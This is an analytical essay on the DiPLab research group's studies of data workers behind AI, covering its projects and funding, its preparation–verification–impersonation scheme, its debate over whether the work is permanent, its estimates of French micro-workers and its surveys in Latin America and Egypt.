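# DiPLab: Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli's research on the human labour behind AI

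## The research group, its projects and its partners

DiPLab, short for Digital Platform Labor, is a research group at Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli founded it to study the people who prepare, check and sometimes stand in for AI systems, and the companies that connect those people to AI producers. Its members have done surveys and fieldwork in about twenty countries, as Casilli and Tubaro (2024) report in *Temps, Genre et Micro-travail*.

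Tubaro and Casilli study data work, their term for the human labour that produces, labels, checks or corrects the data behind AI systems. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro et al., 2024) introduces the term with the example of traffic images. A company developing a self-driving car needs software that recognises a person crossing the road, and the software learns from photographs in which someone has marked the pedestrians and bicycles. Data work also includes recording voice samples, transcribing audio and deciding which social media posts are offensive.

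Micro-work is work that a client splits into small tasks and pays for by the piece, such as per photograph. DiPLab usually used this term in its early studies. Casilli and Tubaro still use both terms, "micro-work" to emphasise how fragmented the activity is and "data work" to emphasise the datasets it produces.

AI producers can obtain data work through platforms or subcontractors. A data work platform is a website, such as Microworkers or Clickworker, that passes clients' tasks to registered workers who are not its employees. Anyone can sign up to some of these platforms, but Microsoft and Google have also run private ones, UHRS and RaterHub. A subcontractor is a company that hires its own workers, formally or informally, to do data work for client firms. In Madagascar, for instance, small companies label data for French startups. The AI supply chain is the whole sequence of clients, intermediaries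 and workers involved. It can be long, because a subcontractor may pass part of the job on to a smaller one.

Data workers, unlike delivery or ride-hailing workers, can work from anywhere. Clients who hire online freelancers for design or programming pick a particular person, but Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* that data tasks are short and standardised enough to go to an undefined crowd. The pay reflects this difference: Casilli and colleagues cite 2021 estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, that freelancers on platforms earn 7.6 dollars an hour on average and data workers 3.3.

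Microwork became established in the second half of the 2000s, after Amazon launched its Mechanical Turk platform. For years, most research on it focused on that platform, and so on workers in the United States and, to a lesser extent, India. DiPLab began in France and then extended its research to French-, Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, which earlier studies had mostly overlooked.

### The founders

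Tubaro trained as an economist and, according to ISRF's *Professor Paola Tubaro*, "gradually morphed into a sociologist". Tubaro is a research professor at CNRS, the French national research organisation, and belongs to CREST, a centre for economics and statistics at Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Tubaro specialises in social network science, which examines markets and organisations through the ties between the people in them. Casilli is professor of sociology at Télécom Paris, an engineering school within the same institute, and wrote *En attendant les robots* (2019), a book on digital labour published in English in 2025 as *Waiting for Robots*.

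Before DiPLab, Tubaro and Casilli wrote together about online communities of people with eating disorders and about whether social media were ending privacy. In *Publications*, Casilli also lists joint computer simulations, including one of how censoring social media might have affected the riots in the United Kingdom.

### From one country to several

The first project was OPLa (Organizing Platform Labor), which ran from 2017 to 2019. The union confederation Force Ouvrière paid for part of it through IRES, an institute for economic and social research. MSH Paris-Saclay, a centre for the social sciences, and France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the French government, paid for the rest. The project aimed to map micro-work across an entire industrial country, France, where nobody had yet done so. It led to the 2019 report by Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, *Micro-work in France.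 Behind Automation, New Forms of Precarious Labour?*, which estimates the number of workers and presents a survey of users of one Paris platform.

The team learned that a study confined to France would miss work that crossed borders. Tasks from French clients were reaching workers in French-speaking Africa, while workers in France were often serving foreign clients through international intermediaries.

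HUSh (The Human Supply Chain behind Smart Technologies) was the attempt to follow the tasks across borders. ANR, the French national research agency, gave it 348,300 euros for 42 months from December 2019. Casilli coordinated it from Télécom Paris, and the partner was LRI, the computer science laboratory where Tubaro then worked. In his summary for ANR's *The HUman Supply cHain behind smart technologies*, Casilli set five objectives:

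1. Study how firms use micro-work to outsource, above all small and medium-sized firms that recruit through a platform because they do not run one of their own.
2. Compare the business models of local and specialised platforms, including how they set prices, how they govern themselves and how open they are to the public.
3. Map the routes by which tasks leave one country for another, and compare them with the patterns already known from the English-speaking world.
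4. Link the business models to working conditions.
5. Develop guidelines for managers and policymakers, and assess whether these could improve conditions for workers.

The team had already surveyed users of a well-known French platform and interviewed 92 people at length. It also held transaction records from one of the big international platforms and a large store of posts from an online forum for micro-workers. It planned to survey 2,000 small and medium-sized French firms three times about their use of micro-work and AI, to see whether use was growing. It also planned to collect more data online, by scraping websites and by agreement with platforms, and to conduct two sets of 40 to 50 interviews. One set was for company managers, union representatives and other local stakeholders, and the other was for micro-workers, platform operators and business intermediaries in emerging and developing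 countries.

This is a sensible design for the first four objectives. The fifth is harder because little in the planned data could show whether adopting a guideline raises anyone's pay. The team also changed its plan and surveyed German firms as well as French ones, working with the public investment bank Bpifrance and ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim.

TRIA (Le Travail de l'Intelligence Artificielle, "the work of artificial intelligence") ran from 2020 to 2022, overlapping with HUSh, with funding from CNRS and MSH Paris-Saclay. The group studied links between Europe and Africa in HUSh, and Spain and Latin America in TRIA, where workers more often deal directly with international platforms. A survey in Brazil followed in 2023.

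Members also took part in two broader projects. In a 2020 report for SWIRL (Slash Workers and Industrial Relations), which the European Commission funded, they compared platform labour in six European countries. BOBCAT, a project for the French labour ministry's research and statistics department (DARES), compared the business models of companies that supply labour to other companies through digital services. Its final report came out in 2022.

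The group then returned to Europe with EnCOre (European Microworkers Communication and Outreach), which ran in nine countries from March 2023 to April 2024. The Left group in the European Parliament supported the project, which surveyed micro-workers and brought them to a forum at the Parliament. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin and the DAIR Institute co-published its report. Force Ouvrière and IRES again provided funding for TaFF, a 2024 study of women's micro-work and the use of time.

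Some of these funders have a stake in the subject. A union confederation that wants to represent platform workers paid for the first French study and for TaFF, and a parliamentary group that campaigns on platform work paid for EnCOre. This is not evidence that the funding influenced the results, and HUSh and TRIA, the projects behind most of the international fieldwork, had ordinary public research funding. But the funders' interests are still relevant when a report goes beyond describing what workers said and recommends what unions or legislators should do.

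### Who else does the work

Much of the research depends on people other than the founders. Clément Le Ludec, then at MSH Paris-Saclay, worked on the first attempt to count French micro-workers, which he and Tubaro describe in *Combien de personnes micro-travaillent en France ?*. He later studied outsourcing between France and Madagascar with Maxime Cornet, who had also worked on the SWIRL report. Marion Coville, of the University of Nantes, co-wrote the 2020 article that sorts data work by its function in AI production and a 2022 article on women who do this work. Chiara Belletti brought econometrics to the research. Her doctoral thesis follows all the recorded activity on one international platform from 2016 to 2021.

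For its work on Latin America, the group relied on researchers who knew the countries. Juana Torres-Cierpe co-wrote the work on Venezuela and the rest of the region, and also did the exploratory surveys in France that prepared for TaFF. Matheus Viana Braz, a psychologist at the State University of Maringá, had written about micro-work in Brazil before co-writing the group's 2023 report on the country. The research foundation of the state of Minas Gerais partly funded the Brazilian fieldwork. Mariana Fernández Massi and Julieta Longo added Argentina to a comparison with Brazil and Venezuela. Myriam Raymond works on Egypt.

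Milagros Miceli, an associate researcher of DiPLab, came with a research programme of her own. A sociologist and computer engineer, she has studied data workers since 2018 and leads the Data Workers' Inquiry. *The Team*, published by the Inquiry, describes it as a joint project of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin. Miceli is also first author of the EnCOre report. More recent arrivals include Thomas Le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher who worked on EnCOre, and the economic sociologist Mathilde Abel, an associate professor at Télécom Paris who combines institutional economics with computational analysis of text.

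### The network and the films

Tubaro and Casilli also co-founded the International Network on Digital Labor (INDL), which organises conferences for researchers on platform work and AI. Casilli traces it to a European network he set up with friends in 2017, while INDL dates its own start to 2019. A colloquium in Paris in June 2019 brought researchers together and presented the findings on France.

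The Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF) gave the network a small-group grant for 2020–21. Casilli and Tubaro's project description, *Consolidating the International Network on Digital Labour (C-INDL)*, describes plans for two two-day workshops, one in Milan on the links between digital labour and AI and one in Edinburgh on the history of the gig economy. Doctoral students would organise their own colloquium at each workshop. The founders also wanted union leaders, policymakers and journalists to attend, partly to help them negotiate with platforms.

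The meetings have since grown a lot. The sixth annual conference took place in Berlin in October 2023. For the eighth, in Bologna in September 2025, INDL scheduled nearly 200 talks and posters, as well as a day with data workers inside a data centre. Two of the Bologna organisers, Federico Chicchi and Marco Marrone, had earlier edited a journal issue with Casilli that included results from HUSh. INDL also holds regional meetings. Its second conference on the Middle East and Africa took place online in November 2025, with the University of Angers and a research centre at the American University in Cairo, in collaboration with the ILO and DiPLab. The first North American symposium followed at Yale on 29 April 2026, with funding from the university's MacMillan Center, according to INDL's *Workers Building, Using, and Resisting AI*.

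The organisers set the ninth annual conference for 9–11 September 2026 at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva, with AI supply chains as the theme. INDL's call for papers, *AI Supply Chains*, lists DiPLab as an organiser alongside the ILO, Yale and a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The organisers invite work on how companies buy data labour, including the return on investment of treating workers fairly, so the call is aimed well beyond the sociologists who started the network.

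Casilli has also taken the research to television with *Invisibles. Les travailleurs du clic* (2020), four twenty-minute episodes about click workers that he made with Henri Poulain and Julien Goetz for France Télévisions. He has since presented a second documentary, *In the Belly of AI*, on the Italian station Radio Onda Rossa.

### What is running in 2026

The largest current grant is for VOLI (Voices from Online Labour), which Tubaro coordinates from CREST. ANR is paying 567,338 euros over 48 months from January 2024. That would take the project to the end of 2027, though Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, a partner, lists it as active until September 2028. ANR lists laboratories as partners, including Casilli's department at Télécom Paris, but does not mention DiPLab, so VOLI is strictly speaking a project of DiPLab's founders and their institutions.

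In *Voices from Online Labour*, Tubaro sets out to study how inequalities of gender and race persist on labour platforms, working with linguists and the speech technology company Vocapia Research. The linguists get speech data with detailed social information about the speakers. Transcribing audio is one of the jobs that data workers do, and the partners also build and test better tools for automating it.

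The other current strand is legal. In AI-WORLd, members of DiPLab work with the engineers of Reversing.works and with Intérêt à Agir, a French organisation that brings lawsuits in the public interest. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers' rights litigation* describes three steps: interviews with 30 "AI trainers" who work for one platform in the European Union, a technical check of what personal data the platform collects, and then legal action. They had done 27 interviews by mid-April 2025. They say the European AI & Society Fund funds the project. The grant is very probably the 200,000 euros listed for Intérêt à Agir in the fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable*, since the purpose and the legal grounds match. The fund gave Reversing.works a separate 80,000 euros to help unions and workers challenge the platforms that employ them.

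Those grants covered about a year, but the litigation has continued with other funding. Digital Freedom Fund's *Exploitation of workers who train AI systems* lists an ongoing grant of 100,741 euros, again to Intérêt à Agir rather than DiPLab, for two legal proceedings. In September 2026, a French union federation and two Kenyan organisations served a formal notice on the outsourcing company Teleperformance, relying on research by Intérêt à Agir and DiPLab among the company's current and former content moderators in Nairobi.

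## What data workers do for AI, and whether AI will stop needing them

Data workers do three kinds of job for AI producers. They make the data a system learns from, check what the system produces, and sometimes do by hand what customers think the system does. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, call these functions preparation, verification and impersonation.

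The scheme comes from the group's fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018. The team asked users of a Paris platform to describe the last task they had done, interviewed some of them at length, and compared their answers with what platforms were advertising to clients. The team had expected to find only preparation, but learned about impersonation from people at start-ups and about verification from the workers.

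### A voice assistant from start to finish

Preparation includes both generating data and annotating it. For a voice assistant, generating data means recording people. Many of the French workers had read short sentences aloud for a few cents, and some had recorded five ways of asking about the weather. Developers need a wide range of voices, accents and background noises. For a French product, they also need people in France, who know how to pronounce the names of French cities and celebrities. Other workers then annotate the recordings by transcribing them and labelling the tone of voice and the speaker's mood, gender and age, as Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues explain in *Where does AI come from?* (2025).

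Clients often don't tell workers what the annotation is for. One unemployed 25-year-old circled tomatoes in photographs of salads and could not see the point, since everyone knows what a tomato is. A teacher who did the same task guessed correctly that it was for a nutrition app.

Impersonation happens when a company offers an AI product and a person does some or all of its job. The best example for voice is Google Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to book tables. In May 2019 people were still making up to a quarter of the calls. Some start-ups relied on people much more. A former intern at a company that sold personalised luxury travel told the team that its supposedly automated recommendations came from workers in Madagascar, and that the company did no machine learning.

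Tubaro and colleagues attribute this largely to cost, because machine learning requires powerful hardware, expensive engineers and good data. But impersonation is not always fraudulent. The founders of Julie Desk, an assistant that schedules meetings by email, answered every request themselves for eight months to learn what to automate.

Verification means checking the output of a system that already works. J., a transcriber, did this for six months on the French version of a big technology company's voice assistant. She listened to clips of users, typically 3 to 15 seconds long, and corrected any mistakes in the assistant's transcription. She also tagged noises that might explain the errors. Users did not know that anyone was listening. Other workers scored search results for relevance or corrected the text that software had extracted from scanned invoices.

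### Where the functions overlap

J.'s job is hard to classify under the scheme. Her corrected transcripts were also new training data, so she was preparing the next version of the assistant while she verified the current one. The team classes her work as verification because it came after the algorithm had run.

If J. had corrected each transcription before the assistant replied, she would have been doing part of its work, which is close to impersonation. Julie Desk later operated like this. The company said its software got 80% of cases right and people corrected the other 20%, but an operator approved every reply before it went out. Tubaro and colleagues use the company as an example of both impersonation and verification. They describe the three functions as poles, with many real jobs in between. They also found work that fits none of the three, such as "click farms", where people are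 paid to like or share pages. They suggest calling this "AI disruption", since it corrupts the signals that search engines and rating systems rely on.

I would put the newer work on chatbots in the same in-between area. Workers who rate a chatbot's answers are checking outputs, but the developer wants the ratings to train the model further. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, also counts red teaming as verification. Red teaming means deliberately provoking a model to find out what harmful things it will produce. Developers often do it before release, whereas the 2025 definition of verification refers to checks after release. The scheme is still a good guide to what workers do, but it would be a poor basis for counting them, because one hour of work can belong to two functions.

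### The argument that the work is permanent

The most ambitious claim of the 2020 article is that data work is a structural part of AI production, and will not disappear when the technology matures. The argument has four premises:

1. AI will continue to be based on machine learning, which needs data.
2. People have to generate and annotate much of that data, and the need never ends because products must adapt to changing conditions.
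3. People have to check the outputs, whatever the method of learning.
4. Algorithms will always fail in some cases, and companies will use people for these as long as people are cheaper.

The authors acknowledge that a return to hand-written rules, or some new approach, could change the balance between people and machines, and that demand for workers might collapse if investors lost interest in AI. They don't claim that the work will stay on platforms or that the tasks will stay small.

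The fieldwork supports the premises as a description of 2018, but it can't show that people will "always" be necessary. The authors infer that from how machine learning worked at the time. They also say that they began the fieldwork expecting data work to be structural, and that they were not testing a hypothesis in the strict sense.

The first premise has held up well, since investment has grown enormously and today's systems learn from far more data than those of 2020. The other three are more doubtful.

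### Models that label, grade and write their own data

Developers now use AI models to label data, rate other models' answers and write new training examples. This challenges the premise that people have to prepare the data.

Tubaro and colleagues discuss early versions of automated labelling that already existed in 2020. Some tools drew rough outlines around the cars in a traffic image and left the worker to adjust them. Others learned from a sample that people had labelled, labelled the rest, and sent the uncertain cases back to people. The researchers argue that automation changes the task without removing the worker. As software took over the rough work, clients began to ask for "semantic segmentation", in which every pixel of an image gets a label. This cost a few dollars per image, compared with less than ten cents for drawing boxes around objects.

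That argument was strong for the tools of 2020, which could do only one narrow job. It is weaker for general models that can also take over the finer task. Some cases will probably always be uncertain for the model, but the argument doesn't establish how many.

Checking has changed too. In 2020 Tubaro and Casilli wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, was only practical in areas such as games. It now teaches models to write software, because a computer can test whether a program runs and gives the right result without a person looking at each attempt. Even if outputs must be verified, it doesn't follow that a person must do it.

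Most other work has no such test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have responded by paying billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as a good financial analysis or a good advertisement. One of them, a content marketer who goes by the name Katya, joined a project with several hundred others. For each task, which took hours, they wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer, then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers.

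This is still skilled human labour. But a developer can apply one list of criteria to a huge number of answers, while J. could only correct one clip at a time. So people may set the standards for far more outputs than they could check. People also still check outputs. Katya's next project was to assess real conversations between a chatbot and its users, for tone and for whether the chatbot had followed instructions.

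Of the three functions, impersonation looks the most at risk from automation, since it depends on people being cheaper than software. Tubaro and colleagues expect that each new problem companies try to automate will create new work for people. That could keep the total amount of human work up for a long time, but at Julie Desk, workers went from writing every reply to correcting a fifth of them.

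Casilli still held this view in 2025, when he told Arets in an interview in *The myth of automation* that data work will remain necessary for as long as anyone develops AI, because developers have to keep training their systems, adapting them to new customers and checking them for errors. This is a reasonable argument that some human input will still be needed, but we can infer little from it about how much.

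### Lawyers at 400 dollars an hour

The 2020 article is mostly about short tasks that almost anyone can do, but part of the demand has since moved to experts. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising 400 dollars an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, the start-up that hired Katya, says it pays its contractors more than 4 million dollars a day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts their number at 30,000. The average is about 130 dollars a day each, so very few can be earning the lawyers' rate for a full day.

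The shift does little to weaken the claim that the work will last, and the authors had allowed for tasks that are no longer "micro". The shift is a bigger problem for *Where does AI come from?*, where Tubaro and colleagues still describe data work as "lower-level functions" and write that the newer, more complex tasks add only limited value. AI companies are evidently willing to pay a lot for some of these tasks.

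Casilli says in *Behind every algorithm* that AI producers have recruited a few specialists since ChatGPT came out, but that most of the workforce is still poorly paid and does fragmented work. He thinks companies draw attention to the specialists to impress investors.

Casilli's main example is Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025). In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a blog post from that September, Casilli calls the deal an acquisition, although Meta bought less than half the company, and compares the business to a Ponzi scheme. The evidence he cites supports a more modest criticism, though still a damaging one. Leaked documents indicated that Scale had hired "experts" in bulk without proper vetting. Journalists at Africa Uncensored found that thousands of highly qualified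 "AI tutors" had sat idle for months while people on minimal wages kept doing the work.

I think this shows that Scale oversold its experts, but customers may still have had a use for real ones. In the same post, Casilli reports that Meta was unhappy with the quality of Scale's data and turned to Mercor and Surge, as you would expect from a customer that cared about expertise.

Casilli is probably right about the number of people. He told Leiderfarb, in *AI depends on millions of poor micro-workers*, that some platforms for simple tasks grew from about 400,000 workers to two or three million during the pandemic, and Mercor is tiny by comparison. But experts could easily be a small minority of data workers and receive a large share of the money. Four million dollars a day is about 1.5 billion a year, and Tubaro cites a market research firm's estimate that the entire market for data work was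 worth 3.77 billion dollars in 2024 and will reach 17.1 billion by 2030. Such estimates are rough, and firms define the market differently.

Higher pay has not made the work secure. Katya's project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. She had to install monitoring software, and her managers called the customer only "the client", so she knew as little about the purpose of her work as the man with the tomatoes. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists others who do this better-paid work: professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, employees working a second job in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find anything else.

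### More work in total, less for each answer

AI companies can spend more on data work every year and still need less of it for each task their models perform. If a company doubles its data workforce while its model goes from answering a million questions a day to a hundred million, the human labour behind each answer falls by 98%.

This doesn't refute the claim that data work is structural, which only means that the need for it never falls to zero. The claim that AI is labour-intensive is harder to defend. Tubaro writes that AI is more labour-intensive than talk of automation suggests, "and increasingly so", and supports this with the market forecast. But a growing market shows only that companies are buying more data work. To show that AI is becoming more labour-intensive, we would need to compare that spending with the industry's output or its other costs.

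Casilli's replies concern the total amount of human labour AI needs. The title of *Je weiter der Ausbau der künstlichen Intelligenz voranschreitet* (Casilli and Kill, 2024) states that the need for human labour grows as AI expands. According to Creatives Unite's *Don’t believe the hype of DeepSeek & Open AI*, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention for building its models cheaply, Casilli objected that AI has a small front office of well-paid engineers and a back office of millions of badly paid workers. Both statements could be true while the labour per answer falls, but the total matters more to people who depend on these tasks for a living.

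### The wider thesis of *Waiting for Robots*

In *Waiting for Robots*, Casilli applies the argument to work in general. He told Leiderfarb that automation disrupts jobs and makes them more precarious but does not destroy them, and that companies use robots as a pretext for eroding workers' rights. The work continues out of sight, often in another country. In *My New Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Is Out Now*, Casilli (2025) calls the idea that AI will replace human workers a myth.

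This goes beyond the 2020 article in two ways. First, the article covers people who do paid tasks, while the book also counts drivers, couriers and ordinary social media users as workers. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025), a chapter based on the book, gives the example of reCAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to read distorted text or pick out objects in pictures. Their answers have helped Google to digitise books and Waymo to develop self-driving cars. Casilli compares this to housework, which also creates value without pay or recognition.

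The categories overlap. In October 2025 Uber announced that its US drivers could earn money between rides by doing small tasks, such as uploading photos, to train AI. Casilli (2025) points out in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* that the company had been collecting data from its drivers for years, and that only the payment was new.

But the broader definition counts everyone who writes a post or solves a reCAPTCHA as a worker, so any system that learns from human data depends on labour, and no advance in AI could prove otherwise. The 2020 claim is more useful because we can test it by looking at whether companies still pay people to prepare data, check outputs and fill in for software.

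The second extension is to employment as a whole, which the 2020 article deliberately left aside. Casilli told Arets that studies predicting the loss of almost half of all jobs had been wrong, and that global unemployment had not risen. He argued that employers usually give people new tasks when a machine can do most of their old ones, whereas the studies were based on the assumption that the job would disappear. Publishers Weekly's review of *Waiting for Robots* mentions his examples of Japan and South Korea, which combine heavy automation with low unemployment.

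This is decent evidence about earlier machines but much weaker evidence about systems that can write software. Total unemployment is also a poor guide to what happens in any one occupation. Katya went into content marketing for the stability, and AI then automated much of that work. She did find other work, as Casilli would predict, but it lasted two days and consisted of training the kind of system that had replaced her. Unemployment figures would barely reflect the change, because the ILO's standard definition counts anyone who does an hour of paid work in a week as employed.

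## How the group counts and surveys platform workers, and what it found

### Counting workers who appear in no register

Official statistics miss most micro-workers. Labour force surveys ask about a person's main job, and most French micro-workers do tasks on the side. They usually earn too little to show up in tax records. Some don't think of a two-minute task as work, so they wouldn't mention it to an interviewer. Platforms do publish how many people have opened accounts, but rarely by country, and they have a reason to report high numbers, because a large pool of workers attracts clients.

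Tubaro, Le Ludec and Casilli (2020), in *Counting ‘micro-workers’*, tried to get from these totals to a figure for France. They picked seven platforms that people in France could use, including Amazon Mechanical Turk and Foule Factory, the Paris platform whose users the group surveyed. Together the seven claimed over 11 million accounts worldwide. The researchers then made three estimates:

1. **Registered: about 260,000.** They took the French share of each platform's web traffic and assumed that the same share of its accounts was French. This gave over 300,000 accounts. Their survey respondents used 1.27 of the platforms each on average, so they reduced the total to avoid counting people twice.
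2. **Regular: about 50,000.** This is the number of people in France who visited the platforms' worker pages each month in the summer of 2018, with the same correction.
3. **Very active: about 15,000.** This comes from "capture-recapture", a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

For the third estimate, the team posted its questionnaire on Foule Factory twice. It got 505 valid responses the first time and 492 the second, with 89 people responding both times. If everyone was equally likely to respond, the first round had reached 89 out of every 492 workers, which puts the whole workforce at 505 × 492 / 89, or 2,792. That is 5.6% of the 50,000 accounts Foule Factory advertised. Applying the same percentage to the 260,000 gives roughly 15,000 workers.

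Each method has its own errors. The first includes everyone who opened an account and never came back. The second includes people who looked at a page and left, and misses those who log in less than once a month. The third can overestimate or underestimate the workforce. Keen workers are more likely to turn up in both rounds, which makes the estimate too low. The correction is to multiply the result by 1 + Var(a)/E(a)², where a is a worker's propensity to take tasks, but two rounds are not enough to estimate how a varies. The correction could make a large difference. One study of Mechanical Turk without it found 7,300 workers, and a later one with it found over 100,000.

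Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2019), in *Emportés par la foule*, pointed out an opposite error, which made the workforce look too big. The team had told workers to answer only once, so fewer of them reappeared in the second round. These critics had run their own survey on Foule Factory that summer. It paid 1.50 euros for about five minutes, which was good pay for the platform, and was often the only task available. They got 305 responses in a day and 559 in a week, but needed 64 days to reach 1,006. They put the platform's workforce at between 1,000 and 3,000, including people who hardly ever worked. Two thirds of their respondents earned less than 5 euros a month.

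The web traffic method had counted almost 7,000 monthly users on Foule Factory. If it overcounted as much elsewhere, the estimate of 50,000 regular workers would fall to between 7,000 and 22,000. Foule Factory was short of tasks and had closed its registrations, so other platforms may have been more active. But the critics seem about right that France had at most a tenth as many micro-workers as reported in headlines.

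Newspapers reported the first version of the estimate, in Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli's *How many people microwork in France?* (2019), as 250,000 micro-workers. The team's announcement of its full report, *Yes but who are the persons who micro-work to make France's AI*, also described more than 250,000 people as "casual" workers. The 2020 article is more careful. It describes this group as registered, calls the figure of 15,000 speculation, and warns that the three figures are not subsets of one another because they come from different methods. Later summaries are less careful. Casilli and colleagues write of the "participation of around 260,000 workers", and Polytechnique Insights' *How digital platforms use underpaid microworkers* says they work at least occasionally.

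Tubaro and colleagues make a good case that dormant accounts matter, because platforms can email idle users when a big order arrives, and this reserve keeps pay low. One secretary they interviewed had dropped out soon after registering and came back after such an email. Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues worry that publishing the number will make workers compete harder, because they will believe they have tens of thousands of rivals.

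### Surveys as paid tasks

The group surveys these workers by posting a questionnaire on a platform as a paid task, and it usually recruits people for interviews the same way. The French questionnaire had 127 questions and ran on Foule Factory in 2018. For Latin America and Spain, the group used Microworkers from December 2020 and Clickworker in 2022. It used Microworkers again for Brazil in 2023 and both platforms for Egypt in 2024.

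This is practically the only way to reach a large number of people who work alone at home. It misses workers whom subcontractors hire directly, people on closed platforms, anyone who quit before the survey appeared, and people who don't want to answer over a hundred questions. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues say that statistical representativeness "hardly" applies, because nobody knows who makes up a platform's population, so there is nothing to compare the sample with.

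They rely instead on using the same questionnaire everywhere. That works fairly well within Latin America but less well for France, where the survey was older and ran on Foule Factory, a platform that accepted only French residents. Women made up 56% of that sample, but an earlier study of four international platforms in Europe found that 60% of workers were men. A 2024 survey that Force Ouvrière published, covering France and other European countries, also found a relatively male workforce, half of it under 28. The female majority in the French sample may therefore be specific to Foule Factory in 2018.

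The country a platform recorded for a respondent may also be wrong. Some Venezuelans told the team that they used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to pose as residents of neighbouring countries and get better tasks. One platform allowed Venezuelans to do no more than 10% of each job, which gave them a strong motive to do this.

Becoming a client also creates ethical problems, which Molina, Tubaro and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Research Ethics in the Age of Digital Platforms*. Scientists like these platforms because they supply participants quickly and cheaply, at any time of year. Molina and colleagues think the usual advice to get informed consent, pay fairly and approve the work promptly is not enough, because it leaves research with a double standard. Ordinary participants have rights that states and international bodies recognise, while micro-workers are "guest workers of digital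 autocracies", with only the platform's rules to protect them. For instance, a worker may feel unable to abandon a survey halfway.

Deciding how much to pay participants is the hardest part. The team offered $5.50 in Latin America and $7 in Spain for a survey that took 29 minutes on average, which is over $11 an hour and several times what these workers normally make. Latin Americans received $7 for a 45-minute interview, at a time when Venezuela's monthly minimum wage had fallen as low as $3.50. Paying less would have meant profiting from the conditions under study, but few people in those conditions can freely turn down two months' minimum wage. Venezuelans and full-time workers were especially keen to be interviewed, and 21 of the 57 interviewees lived in Venezuela.

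Miceli's Data Workers' Inquiry avoids some of these problems by having data workers choose the questions and investigate their own workplaces. The project can therefore reach people in subcontractors' offices who would never see a survey on Microworkers. Researchers still need a questionnaire to estimate what percentage of workers have children or a degree.

### Five countries compared

| Country and survey dates | Questionnaires | Women | University degree | Platforms are main income | Average monthly platform earnings |
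|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | 909 | 56% | 44% | under a third | €21 |
| Argentina, 2020–22 | 220 | 30% | 41% | 31% | $83 |
| Venezuela, 2020–22 | 214 | 36% | 63% | 75% | $70 |
| Brazil, 2023 | 477 | 64% | 43% | 34% | $112 |
| Egypt, 2024 | 639 | 24% | about 70% | not given | $59 |

The team also did about 90 interviews in France and 15 each in Argentina and Brazil. For Venezuela, it reported 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews in its four-country study, but 214 questionnaires and 22 interviews in the later comparison used in the table. The French figure for degrees may include two-year diplomas.

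Workers in all five countries are well educated, and most outside France are under 35. They differ mainly in how they use their earnings, which 68% of those in Venezuela spend on necessities. Platforms pay in dollars, so with Venezuelan inflation at over 300% in 2022, even tiny payments compared well with local wages. Many of the Venezuelan workers are engineers or computer scientists who do tasks full time and start before dawn, when clients in other time zones post them. Tubaro and colleagues call this a "virtual brain drain" because these people stay in the country but their skills do not benefit its economy. The tasks are simple, so workers use their skills mainly to cope with power cuts, old computers and payment restrictions.

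Argentina had high inflation too, but 55% of workers there put the money into savings. Dollars were worth far more on parallel markets than at the official rate, at one point 136% more, so even a small income in dollars was worth having. Data work brought in an average of 83 dollars a month, compared with 614 for a registered employee. Most workers therefore kept their other jobs and did ten tasks a month or fewer.

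In Brazil, data work attracts people who have struggled in the labour market. One in five respondents was unemployed, and half had held at least two informal jobs. Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024), in *Fabricar os dados*, report average pay of 1.80 dollars an hour for about 15.5 hours a week. Helena, a 54-year-old interviewee, worked on a project to teach robot vacuum cleaners to avoid dog mess. She spent two days moving her dog's mess around the house and took more than 250 photographs, for a few cents each.

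Whether platforms provide a main income or a supplement can't by itself explain the gender balance among workers. France, Brazil and Venezuela fit the common explanation that men predominate where platforms provide the main income, and women where they provide a supplement. But in Argentina, 70% of workers are men, although only 31% of workers depend mainly on platforms. Tubaro and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because getting paid there takes some skill with cryptocurrencies and informal exchange, and the people who already use these are mostly young men.

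### What Egyptian workers earn per hour

In *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) combine the 639 complete questionnaires with ten focus groups, almost all held in 2025, in which 26 people discussed pay or professional identity. They stress that the workers earn little, an average of 58.76 dollars a month when the minimum wage is about 147.

But these workers spend only 12.3 hours a week on platforms, or about 53 hours a month, so they make around 1.10 dollars an hour. The report gives a slightly higher figure, 1.22 dollars, and puts the average hourly rate in Egypt at 1.01. If a full-time job means 40 hours a week, the minimum wage is about 85 cents an hour. Data work therefore pays somewhat more per hour than the minimum wage, though comparing a part-time income with a full-time wage makes it look as if it pays less.

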